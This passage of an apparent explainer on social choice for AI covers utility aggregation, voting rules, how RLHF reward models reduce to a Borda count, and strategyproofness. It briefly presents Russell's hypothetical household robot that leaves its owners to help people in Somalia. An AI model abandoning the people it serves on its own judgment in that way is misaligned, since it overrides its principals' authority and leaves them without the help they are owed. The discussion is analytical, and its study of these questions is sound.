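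Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, cite a court case about an overloaded longboat in 1841. A seaman called Holmes had helped throw passengers overboard, and the judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot. Epstein and Segal keep the Pareto condition but replace independence with weaker conditions, including a preference for tossing a coin in cases like Diamond's. The group then maximises a quadratic function of people's expected utilities instead of a sum.

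A simple example is the product of two people's expected utilities. If having the heater is worth 2 and going without is worth 1, giving it to Ann scores 2 × 1 = 2. Tossing a coin gives each of them an expected utility of 1.5, which scores 2.25. The sum is 3 in both cases.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that by this reasoning the group would have to keep tossing forever. If Ann wins the toss, the group again faces a choice between giving her the heater and tossing a coin for it, so it should toss again. Epstein and Segal answer that a fair-minded group would take the first toss into account. Tossing again only when Ann wins would give Bob a 75% chance of getting the heater.

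Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the natural lottery that gives people their genes and circumstances. Epstein and Segal reply that the natural lottery may make another one unnecessary. But their theory doesn't specify when a group should start counting people's past luck, so if Ann was born with poor circulation, it is unclear whether she counts as having already lost a lottery.

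A system that maximises the sum can still toss a coin when two outcomes are exactly equal. The two approaches differ when one person gains slightly more. If the heater is worth 2.1 to Ann, maximising the sum means giving it to her, and doing so every day of a cold winter. Maximising the product still means tossing a coin, which scores 2.33, compared with 2.1 for giving Ann the heater.

### Where the weights come from

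Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist but not what they should be. In the office example, suppose Omar and Lena each have a weight of 1 and Ruth has a weight of *r*. The weighted totals are 12 for 19 °C, 10 + 4*r* for 21 °C and 6 + 10*r* for 23 °C. The total is highest at 19 °C if *r* is below a half, at 21 °C if *r* is between a half and two thirds, and at 23 °C if *r* is above two thirds.

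We can't learn *r* from Ruth's own choices, because they fit her utilities on any scale. The noisy-choice model doesn't solve this. In that model, people choose more consistently when the differences in utility are larger or when β is higher, and their choices don't show which is the cause. Designers who assume the same β for everyone will therefore give more weight to people who choose consistently. If Omar is tired and often presses the wrong button, his preferences will count for less.

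Harsanyi compared the weights to probabilities. A rational person has to act as though hypotheses had definite probabilities, even when there is too little evidence to support them, and he thought a rational group likewise has to act as though it could compare people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem neither assumes nor provides such comparisons. A group with a complete ranking already has weights, but designers trying to choose a ranking still need a way to find the weights.

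One approach is to require impartiality, meaning that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. This leads to equal weights on a common scale. Another is to imagine an observer who is equally likely to end up in each person's place, with that person's tastes. Harsanyi showed that a rational observer would rank outcomes by people's average utility. Both approaches require comparisons between people. For example, the observer would have to decide whether being Ruth at 23 °C is better than being Omar at 19 °C.

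Harsanyi thought such comparisons were difficult but meaningful. People make them whenever they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He proposed a function V(A, R), where A is a person's situation and R is the characteristics that shape their tastes, such as upbringing and genes. If V were known, it would give everyone's utility on the same scale. He admitted that our estimates of V are poor, especially for people whose backgrounds are very different from our own. For example, if a group claimed to get great pleasure from an obscure form of abstract art, he might be unable to tell whether they were deceiving themselves.

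To add utilities, a system must compare *differences* in utility between people, such as whether Ruth gains more than Omar loses. Protecting the worst-off person instead requires comparing *levels* of utility, because the system must know who is worse off to begin with.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing people's utilities with a unit taken from the economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. But if everyone's smallest noticeable increase counts equally, someone who notices finer differences will count as gaining more from the same pay rise.

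### Two ways to put people on one scale

Designers could avoid judging people's feelings by rescaling each person's utilities so that everyone has equal influence. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare several ways to do this in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. One gives everyone the same *range*, the distance between their highest and lowest utility. Another gives everyone the same *variance*, the average squared distance of their utilities from their mean.

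Suppose Ann and Bob have to choose one of four options. Their utilities already have the same range, from 0 to 1, but Ann's have a variance of 0.182 and Bob's have a variance of 0.25. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation makes the variances equal.

| Option | Ann | Bob | Total with equal ranges | Ann, rescaled | Bob, rescaled | Total with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
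| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.35 | 0 | **2.35** |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 | **1.05** | 0.12 | 2 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Option 2 wins if Ann's and Bob's utilities are scaled to have equal ranges, but option 1 wins if they are scaled to have equal variances. Ann cares about one option and is almost indifferent between the others, so her utilities are less spread out than Bob's. Equalising the variances therefore raises the weight of her utilities by about 17% relative to his.

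Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that equalizing the variance of people's utilities is the best way to give everyone an "equal say". This may share influence fairly, but it doesn't show how much anyone gains. Ann might care desperately about option 1 while Bob only mildly prefers options 2 and 3, yet after rescaling their utilities would have the same variance.

The result also depends on which options the system includes when it rescales. Suppose someone adds a fifth option, worth 0 to Ann and −1 to Bob. Nobody wants it, but it doubles Bob's range, so equalising the ranges halves his numbers relative to Ann's. Option 1 now scores 1 and option 2 scores 0.55, so the winner changes. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that, unless one person dictates the result, no scaling that satisfies the Pareto condition can avoid this kind of dependence or be immune to lying.

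Rescaling separately for each decision causes another problem. When there are only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent gets the same difference in utility between the options, so adding utilities becomes a majority vote. Among three people, majorities can then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that every method of this type can produce such cycles. They prefer to scale utilities once, across all the decisions that might arise, but an office manager would find it hard to list them all.

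Averaging over hypotheses about one principal also requires a common scale. Suppose a system gives equal probability to two hypotheses about Ruth, where one assigns her Ann's utilities and the other assigns her Bob's. The average for each option is half the total in the table, so the system should choose option 2 if the two utility functions are scaled to have equal ranges, and option 1 if they are scaled to equal variances. We can't tell from Ruth's choices which scaling is right. Philosophers face a similar problem when they try to average over rival moral theories.

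Comparing utilities may be easier for one person if the hypotheses about their preferences share a reference point. If Ruth values an hour of free time equally under both hypotheses, that hour can serve as the unit. A common unit is less convincing for comparisons between people. Pounds are convenient, but using them gives more weight to people who can afford to pay more.

### When people hold different beliefs

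Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, drops that assumption. He considers people who jointly choose a machine's policy, each judging policies by their own beliefs. They want the policy to be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy is better for one of them without being worse for another.

Suppose the machine has made observations *o*. Critch proves that it must choose the action that maximises

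w_A × P_A(o) × E_A[u_A | o, action] + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B[u_B | o, action].

Here w_A and w_B are the starting weights, P_A(o) is the probability that Ann's beliefs gave to the observations, given the machine's earlier actions, and E_A is an expectation based on her beliefs. The machine multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it observed, so people gain influence when they predict better than others. If Ann and Bob have the same beliefs, P_A(o) and P_B(o) are equal and have no effect, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

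The proof treats Ann and Bob as two hypotheses about one imaginary principal. Under each hypothesis, the world works as that person believes, and that person's utility is the one to maximise. The starting weights on the two hypotheses are the prior, and Bayes' rule moves weight towards the hypothesis that predicted the observations better.

Suppose Ann and Bob own a car together, and a scheduling assistant decides who gets it tomorrow. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 90%, and Bob thinks it is 10%. Whatever the weather, having the car all day is worth 30 to either of them, half a day is worth 20, and no car is worth 0. These utilities come from Critch's example, in which a robot divides a cake.

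| Plan | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Half a day each | 20 | 20 |
| All day for Ann if it rains, for Bob if it is dry | 27 | 27 |

Both prefer the second plan, which works as a bet on the weather. If their weights start equal, rain makes Ann's weight nine times Bob's. Giving her the car then scores 9 × 30 = 270, while sharing it scores 9 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 200. A machine with fixed weights cannot carry out this plan, and whichever weights it uses, at least one of the two people expects to do worse.

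The effect builds up. Suppose Ann and Bob make the same forecasts for the following day and treat the two days as independent. If it rains again, the ratio of their weights becomes 81 to 1 and Ann keeps the car. If it is dry, the ratio returns to 1 to 1 and they share it. After losing on the first day, Bob can get the car for at most half of the second.

Desai, Critch and Russell developed the result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) and observed a simple agent that shifts weights in this way. The theorem does not specify the starting weights, and a machine that ignores Bob completely can be Pareto optimal. The theorem also assumes that Ann and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ann has seen a weather forecast and Bob hasn't, Bob would do better to ask her about it than to bet against her.

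### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Ann and Bob agree on the bet only because they disagree about the weather. The bet gives them a total of 30 rather than 40 whether or not it rains. Ann should accept it only if the probability of rain is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third, so no single probability would justify the bet to both.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler make the same point with a duel. Two men agree to fight because each thinks he has a 90% chance of winning. If winning is worth 1 to each man, losing −5 and not fighting 0, each expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 from the fight. The Pareto condition then requires the group to favour the duel, although at least one man must be badly wrong about his chances.

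The economist Philippe Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. Greaves reports a related argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish between applying the Pareto condition before and after the uncertainty is resolved. A group can do both when everyone shares the same probabilities, but the two can conflict when people's beliefs differ.

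Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the Pareto condition only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. Under their conditions, the group adds up people's utilities with fixed weights and takes a weighted average of their probabilities. With equal weights, the assistant would put the chance of rain at 50% and divide the day.

Critch has a practical reason for allowing the bet. If people think a shared machine will serve them badly, they may build rival machines instead of cooperating, which could be dangerous if governments do it. Policies that look better to everyone make cooperation more likely. But he doesn't recommend shifting weights in general, and told Daniel Filan in an interview that it can lead to bad outcomes.

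The objection seems strongest when one party is badly informed. A person who believes a false rumour could agree to a policy that takes away most of her influence once the rumour proves false, even over unrelated decisions. An assistant could reduce this danger by sharing the evidence before anyone agrees to a policy. If Ann and Bob both still want the bet after seeing the forecast, the case for refusing is weaker, since each risks losing only a day with the car.

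### Utility monsters and the Somalia problem

Even with shared beliefs and accurate comparisons, adding utilities can give results many people would reject. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a being that gains far more from resources than anyone else loses by giving them up. Suppose an assistant has ten hours to divide among ten users. Nine of them gain 5 units of utility from their first hour and nothing from further hours. The tenth gains 50 from every hour. Giving everyone one hour produces a total utility of 95, while giving all ten hours to the tenth user produces 500.

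Giving everyone an equal range would prevent this. Each hour would then be worth 0.1 to the tenth user, and the first hour would be worth 1 to each of the others, so everyone would get an hour. But suppose the tenth user needs the assistant to relieve severe pain, while the others want help choosing music. Equal ranges would scale down his need just as they would a utility monster's appetite. Designers therefore can't rely on rescaling alone to protect people from utility monsters, because they also have to judge whose large numbers represent real need. Some designers would exclude certain preferences, such as a wish for others to suffer, which a later section discusses.

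Russell lists utility monsters and what he calls the Somalia problem among the difficulties for a machine that serves many people. In the Somalia problem, a family buys a household robot that gives everyone's preferences equal weight. The robot works out that people in Somalia need its help far more than the family does, and leaves. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* reports a talk in which Russell told a similar story about Sudan. He also described the opposite failure, in which a robot delays plane flights to suit its owner's dinner plans.

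Few families would buy a robot that was likely to leave. A robot that nobody buys helps neither the family nor anyone in Somalia, so even an impartial designer might build robots that stay at home. But this argument depends on the market, so it would not apply to a robot that a government had already paid for, or to a family's robot if it could leave without discouraging future buyers.

One could instead build robots that serve only their owners. Russell rejects this idea, and in *Russell’s Human Compatible* the economist Robin Hanson criticises him for rejecting it. People already hire others to act on their behalf, subject to the law. A later section covers what a duty of loyalty would mean for AI systems.

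One compromise is to give the family extra weight, but it is hard to find a weight that works. Suppose an hour of the robot's work is worth 2 to the family and 50 to people in Somalia. To keep the robot at home, the family's weight must be at least 25 times a stranger's. With that weight, the robot would also cause a stranger a loss of 49 to save the family an hour's housework. Most people think it is worse to harm a stranger than to fail to help one. A weighted sum can't make that distinction if the stranger's utility is the same in both cases.

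## Voting on rankings, and the voting rule inside training from human feedback

Voting avoids having to put different people's utilities on a common scale, but it has its own problems. These problems also affect language models, because the standard way of fitting a reward model amounts to a voting rule.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena ask an assistant to book a venue for the office party.

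| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Park | Restaurant | Bowling alley |
| Omar | Restaurant | Bowling alley | Park |
| Lena | Bowling alley | Park | Restaurant |

Two of the three prefer the park to the restaurant, two prefer the restaurant to the bowling alley, and two prefer the bowling alley to the park. This is a *majority cycle*: whichever venue the assistant books, a majority would prefer one specific alternative. Voting in stages doesn't help, because whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the park faces the restaurant first and the winner then faces the bowling alley, the bowling alley wins. If the restaurant faces the bowling alley first and the winner then faces the park, the park wins.

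In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. His theorem is about rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and produce a group ranking that covers every option and is transitive. He asked for four conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- *The Pareto condition*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
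- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ordering of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group always follows.

No rule satisfies all four. This is easiest to show with three people and a rule that treats all people alike and all options alike. In the party example, every pair of venues splits the group two to one. Independence means that the rule's decision on each pair can depend only on that split, so it must settle all three pairs in the same way. The group's ranking would be a cycle if either the majority or the minority always won, so the rule must treat every two-to-one split as a tie.

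Suppose Ruth and Omar both rank the park first, the restaurant second and the bowling alley third, while Lena ranks the bowling alley first, the park second and the restaurant third. Everyone prefers the park to the restaurant, so the group must rank it higher. But the park ties with the bowling alley, which ties with the restaurant, so a transitive ranking would also have to make the park and the restaurant tie, which is a contradiction. Arrow's proof also covers rules that treat people or options unequally, and shows that the only rules meeting the first three conditions are dictatorships.

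Dropping any of the conditions has a drawback. Majority voting can work well if we drop unrestricted domain and allow only certain kinds of rankings. Suppose each person has a favourite temperature and likes other settings less the further they are from it. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then can't produce a cycle, and the median person's favourite beats every other setting. But venues and most answers to a question can't be ordered along a line the way temperatures can.

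Dropping the Pareto condition allows rules such as listing the venues alphabetically, which is consistent but ignores everyone's preferences. A dictatorship is also consistent, since one person's ranking has no cycles, but it ignores everybody else. Designers could also stop requiring a full ranking and accept a lottery between the venues, as discussed below. Or they could use more information than rankings, since the theorem doesn't cover rules that add utilities on a common scale.

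Independence is the condition that voting theorists most often relax. The *Borda count* gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. The Stanford chapter shows that it meets Arrow's other conditions and a weaker form of independence, which lets the result for two options depend on how many others each voter places between them. That number is a rough sign of how strongly the voter prefers one of the two. But adding an option that can't win may change which option wins. Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their rankings, which the next section covers.

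### The vote inside a reward model

Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, provided that each answer can have any score and the comparisons are plentiful. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let P(a, b) be the share of people who prefer answer *a* to answer *b*, and suppose that all pairs come up equally often. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the fitting chooses the scores *r* that maximise

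Σ P(a, b) × log σ(r_a − r_b),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers.

1. If r_a rises slightly, this total changes at the rate Σ_b [P(a, b) − σ(r_a − r_b)].
2. At the best fit the rate is zero, so Σ_b P(a, b) = Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b).
3. The left side is *a*'s Borda count divided by the number of voters. Adding ½ to both sides, for *a* compared with itself, makes the right side the same increasing function of the score for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher score.

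The equation in the second step already appears in a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

Suppose five people rank three answers. Three people rank A first, B second and C third. The other two rank B first, C second and A third.

| Answer | Points from the three | Points from the two | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | **7** | **0.31** |
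| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1.24 |

A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, but B has the most points and so gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that people will choose A over B 42% of the time, although 60% of them prefer A. It gets this pair wrong because it can match only each answer's total number of wins.

B may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last, whereas two people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majority support, and they report the usual criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

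Small decisions about the data can change the voting rule. Some developers collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. The fitted ranking then orders answers by how many majority contests each one wins (its *Copeland score*), and A comes first. The Stanford chapter adds that developers often sample pairs unevenly. If people compare one type of answer more often than others, beating that type counts for more.

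### Near-copies

Suppose C is a near-copy of B, perhaps the same answer with one adjective changed. Without C, A outscores B by 3 to 2. Including C gives B five extra points and A only three, which puts B ahead by 7 to 6.

Near-copies are common in training data because language models often word the same answer in several ways. The number of versions in the data depends largely on how the developers sampled and filtered the answers, and is weak evidence of what people want.

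*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard fit is sensitive to near-copies and proposes giving each answer a weight. An answer's weight is the chance that it is the nearest answer in the dataset to a point picked at random from the space of possible answers. Two near-copies occupy almost the same place, so they share the weight that one of them would have had alone. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the weights of the two answers compared.

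Suppose X beats Y in 60% of comparisons, Y beats Z in 65%, and X and Z tie. Their win rates sum to 1.10 for X, 1.05 for Y and 0.85 for Z, so X comes first. If someone adds a paraphrase of Z that people like exactly as much as Z, Y gains 0.65 and X gains 0.50, so Y moves ahead by 1.70 to 1.60. Giving each version of Z half the usual weight restores X's lead of 1.10 to 1.05.

In the five-person example, the same weighting would give B and C half weight, but B would still finish narrowly ahead of A because all five people choose B over C. The guarantee assumes that people choose between near-copies almost at random, so it doesn't apply when a small change in wording matters to everyone.

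Developers also have to decide what counts as similar. A crude measure might score "take this with food" and "do not take this with food" as near-copies. Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighting on answers to one prompt, with language models both writing and judging the answers. Near-copies affected the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one. This result supports the theory, but the test was small and had no human judges.

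### Reversing a unanimous preference

Borda count always respects unanimity, because if every voter prefers A to B, each of them gives A at least one more point than B. But the proof that reward models follow Borda count assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from the answers' features with a limited number of parameters, and changing one answer's score changes the scores of others.

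As a result, a reward model can rank B above A even though every person prefers A. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove this for linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. Their construction uses two features, which could be length and friendliness. Two thirds of users value length and friendliness equally. The other third want short answers and don't care about friendliness.

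| Answer | Length | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks A first, B second and C third, and the smaller group ranks them in reverse. Every pair therefore splits the users two to one, and the best fit puts B's score halfway between the other two. A is one unit longer than B, and B is one unit longer and one unit friendlier than C. The two gaps in score can be equal only if the weight on friendliness is zero, so the model scores answers by length alone.

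Both groups prefer a variant of C that is very slightly shorter and friendlier by twice that amount, but the model gives it a lower score than C. The larger group prefers it because the added friendliness outweighs the lost length, and the smaller group prefers it because it is shorter. Ge and colleagues include a close variant of every answer so that adding the new comparisons to the data hardly changes the weights.

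The same failure affects a wide class of fitting methods besides Bradley–Terry. Ge and colleagues also prove that a linear rule can't guarantee unanimity if it uses only the winner of each majority vote. Their alternative fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that a linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. It assumes that each person's own ranking could come from some linear reward.

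Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They suspect the same is true of larger networks.

Their explanation is that the model has something like a budget for differences in score. When people disagree, large differences are penalized because each one makes somebody's choice look very unlikely. The fit uses the budget on the comparisons that affect it most, which are the common ones and those between very different answers. In the example, almost all of the budget goes to the differences between A, B and C, and the tiny difference between C and its variant hardly affects the fit.

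This suggests changing the data instead of the model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects unanimity if at least two people want different things, the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly, and the distance between the two answers is the same in every pair. Even coverage is not enough without equal distances. Developers can equalize the distances by rescaling, but covering every direction evenly may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

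Majorities can still lose under these ideal conditions. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. If 51% of people want one thing and 49% another, a rule that always follows the majority gives the 49% no influence, and a small shift in numbers would reverse every decision.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often such reversals happen with real preferences. They used data from the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. In each vote, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers fitted linear rewards to samples of 500 votes and counted the preferences that each fit reversed.

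| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| New method | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The new method adds a separate correction to each answer's linear score, so that the corrected scores can match every unanimous preference. Where majority preferences form a cycle, it drops enough of them to break the cycle, but never a unanimous one. It keeps the corrections small and penalises the linear part for each preference it gets wrong on its own. Only the linear part is used to score new answers, because they have no corrections.

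These results suggest that reversed unanimous preferences are uncommon but occur outside specially built examples. But the counts come from the same rankings the researchers used for fitting, so they don't show which method would do better on new answers.

### What comparisons hide

Even a perfect fit can't recover how strongly people feel. Suppose 33.8% of users gain 3 units of utility from getting answer A instead of B, and the other 66.2% lose 1 unit. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, the first group chooses A 95.3% of the time and the second group 26.9% of the time. Overall, A wins

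0.338 × 0.953 + 0.662 × 0.269 = 0.50

of the comparisons. The data look exactly as they would if nobody cared which answer they got, yet choosing A would raise average utility by about 0.35.

This happens because choice probabilities level off. Someone who gains 3 units from A already chooses it almost every time, so a gain of 6 would hardly change the data. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the average utilities, even with two people, two answers and unlimited comparisons. For example, A wins 75% of comparisons if both people gain 1.1 units from it. It also wins 75% if one gains 20 units and the other gains nothing, although the average gain is then 10.

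Recording which comparisons came from the same person makes the data more informative. Suppose each user compares A and B twice, making a fresh choice each time. If everyone is indifferent, the two choices match half the time. In the population with the 33.8% minority, they match about 71% of the time, so these data distinguish the two cases.

In practice people would remember their first choice, so asking about a second pair is more useful. Halpern and colleagues report that, when preferences depend linearly on known features and some further conditions hold, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how many people have each type of preference. A designer could then maximise average utility or pursue a more egalitarian goal. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also help, as can recording how long they take to choose. Many labellers already make more than two comparisons,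 so the main practical step may be to record who made each one.

### Lotteries and Nash learning

Scores always produce a transitive ranking, so a reward model can't agree with every majority when the majorities form a cycle. A *maximal lottery* instead picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that the chosen option gets, on average, at least as many votes as any other option or lottery in a head-to-head comparison.

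Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. The maximal lottery picks A with probability ¼, B with probability ½ and C with probability ¼. Against A, it loses by 20 percentage points when it draws B, wins by 40 when it draws C and ties when it draws A. The average is

½ × (−20) + ¼ × 40 + ¼ × 0 = 0.

The averages against B and C are also zero. B gets the largest share because it beats C, A's strongest opponent, and loses only narrowly to A.

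*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to a language model's policy. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the chance that people prefer an answer from policy π to one from policy π′. The method looks for

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

the policy that does best against its toughest rival. The name comes from game theory, because π* is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred answer. Developers approach it by training the language model against earlier versions of itself, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. For a single prompt and without the penalty, the result is the maximal lottery.

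If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. In the five-person example, it picks A whether or not C is there. Adding exact copies of an answer never affects the lottery, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are.

This is also the method's main weakness. The two people who rank A last get A every time, and they still would if they were 49% of the users. Randomising protects people only when there is a cycle. Giving different groups different answers, which a later section discusses, might serve those two people better.

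### How much average utility a voting rule can lose

*Distortion* measures how badly a voting rule can do with the information it has. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the rule achieves. A distortion of 5 means that, for some population, the rule achieves only a fifth of the highest achievable average utility.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for users who choose noisily. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and η (eta) measures how sharply choices respond to them, as β does in the noisy-choice model. If each user makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

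D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. The maximal lottery achieves exactly this. The distortion of Borda count is at most D², which grows like η²/4, and for large η it is at least about η.

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of the maximal lottery | Upper bound for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
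| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The lower limit comes from an example in which a minority's strong preference doesn't show up in the comparisons. Suppose η = 10 and 4.8% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from any other answer, while everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.01 from each other answer. Users then split evenly between any two answers, so no rule can identify A from the comparisons. A's average utility is about 0.048, and each other answer's is about 0.0095. If there are many answers, any rule will usually pick one with about a fifth of A's average utility.

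When each user makes several comparisons, a rule that tracks which choices come from the same person might find A. Borda count and the maximal lottery don't use that information, so the limit still applies to them.

RLHF can do much worse than Borda count when training has to stay close to the starting model. In another example by Gölz and colleagues, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer C that the starting model almost never gives. η is again 10. Most users get a utility of 1 from C, 0.1 from A and 0 from B, while 0.02% of users get 1 from B and 0 from the others.

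Both A and B nearly always lose to C. B wins very slightly more often, because its few supporters choose it almost every time. If C appears in the data 100,000 times as often as A or B, those rare wins give B a higher score than A. Training can't move far towards C, so it moves towards B, although A is worth about 500 times as much on average. In such examples, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with η. The limit of D on Nash learning's distortion still holds.

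In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. They study a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. If the two sets of answers have the same distribution, this method's distortion is of order η, the best possible apart from a constant factor. If the distributions differ, the distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to η times the logarithm of the largest ratio between them. Developers can reduce this risk by collecting comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train.

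These bounds describe the worst population for each rule. A deployed model may serve a different population, so the bounds don't estimate how much it loses. They also assume unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, which real reward models don't have. Inferring η from choices is as hard as inferring β. And because distortion is a ratio, it can be large even when the difference in utility is small. In the example with the hidden minority, picking the wrong answer lowers the average user's utility by less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

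A rule with a better worst case can still do worse for some populations. Suppose that in the five-person example, the three people who prefer A get a utility of 1 from A and 0.9 from B, while the other two get 0 from A and 1 from B. If people nearly always choose what they prefer, the maximal lottery picks A, for a total utility of 3. Borda count picks B, for a total of 4.7.

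## Getting honest reports from people who want different things

A system that adds utilities or counts votes relies on what people report, and some people can gain by reporting something false. Suppose two people share an office. One wants 18 °C and the other wants 24 °C, and the software sets the mean of their requests, 21 °C. If the second person asks for 30 °C, the mean rises to 24 °C and she gets what she wants. The first can reply by asking for 12 °C, which brings the room back to 21 °C. If the software accepts only requests between 10 °C and 30 °C, the first will end up asking for 10 °C and the second for 30 °C. The room settles at 20 °C, and the requests show only which of them wants it warmer.

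Suppose a third person wants 20 °C, and the software uses the median, the middle request. The median of 18, 20 and 24 is 20, and it stays at 20 if the person who wants 24 °C asks for 30 °C. She can move it only by asking for less than 20 °C, which would make the room colder. With the mean, she could get 24 °C by asking for 34 °C. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, and the median is strategyproof here.

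This works because the three people have *single-peaked* preferences, which also prevent majority cycles. Each person likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose instead that the person who wants 24 °C likes 18 °C second best, because staff may go home when the office is that cold, and likes 20 °C least. She can ask for 18 °C, which makes 18 °C the median and leaves her better off than an honest request would.

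With only two people, there is no middle request, but the designers can add a fixed one. If the two people request 18 and 24 °C and the software always adds a request for 21 °C, the median is 21. The mean of the two requests is also 21, but under the median rule neither person can gain by exaggerating. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that, roughly, every strategyproof rule that treats people alike works this way when preferences are single-peaked. The Stanford chapter calls such rules generalized median voter schemes.

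### What the manipulation theorems rule out

Suppose people may have any ranking, not just a single-peaked one, and a rule uses their reports to pick one winner from three or more options that could each win. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always picks the same person's favourite. This result is called the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*. Arrow's theorem, by contrast, concerns whether a group's ranking can be consistent when everyone is honest.

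The theorem covers Borda count. In the earlier five-person example, B beat A by 7 points to 6, although three people ranked A first, B second and C third. If one of the three falsely puts B last, A and B tie. If two of them do, A wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that annotators can have the same incentive to misreport in RLHF, because fitting a reward model amounts to a Borda count.

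A majority vote between two options is still strategyproof. The theorem also doesn't show how often lying helps a voter, and the people in the Borda example would need a good idea of how the others will vote.

Adding chance helps only a little. Gibbard proved in 1978 that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a random mixture of two kinds of rule:

- *duple* rules, which can only ever choose between two fixed options;
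- *unilateral* rules, under which one person chooses from a fixed menu of options or lotteries.

For example, a group could draw two venues at random and vote between them, or draw a person at random and go to that person's favourite. But the first method can choose a venue even when everyone prefers another. Gibbard had already shown in 1977 that drawing a person at random is the only method left if the rule must always pick an option that everybody ranks first.

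This excludes the maximal lottery. When Ruth, Omar and Lena's votes on the party venue form a cycle, the lottery gives each venue a one-third chance. If Ruth falsely ranks the restaurant above the park, the restaurant beats both other venues and wins for certain. If Ruth's utilities are 10 for the park, 8 for the restaurant and 0 for the bowling alley, the lie raises her expected utility from 6 to 8.

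### Misleading a robot that learns by watching

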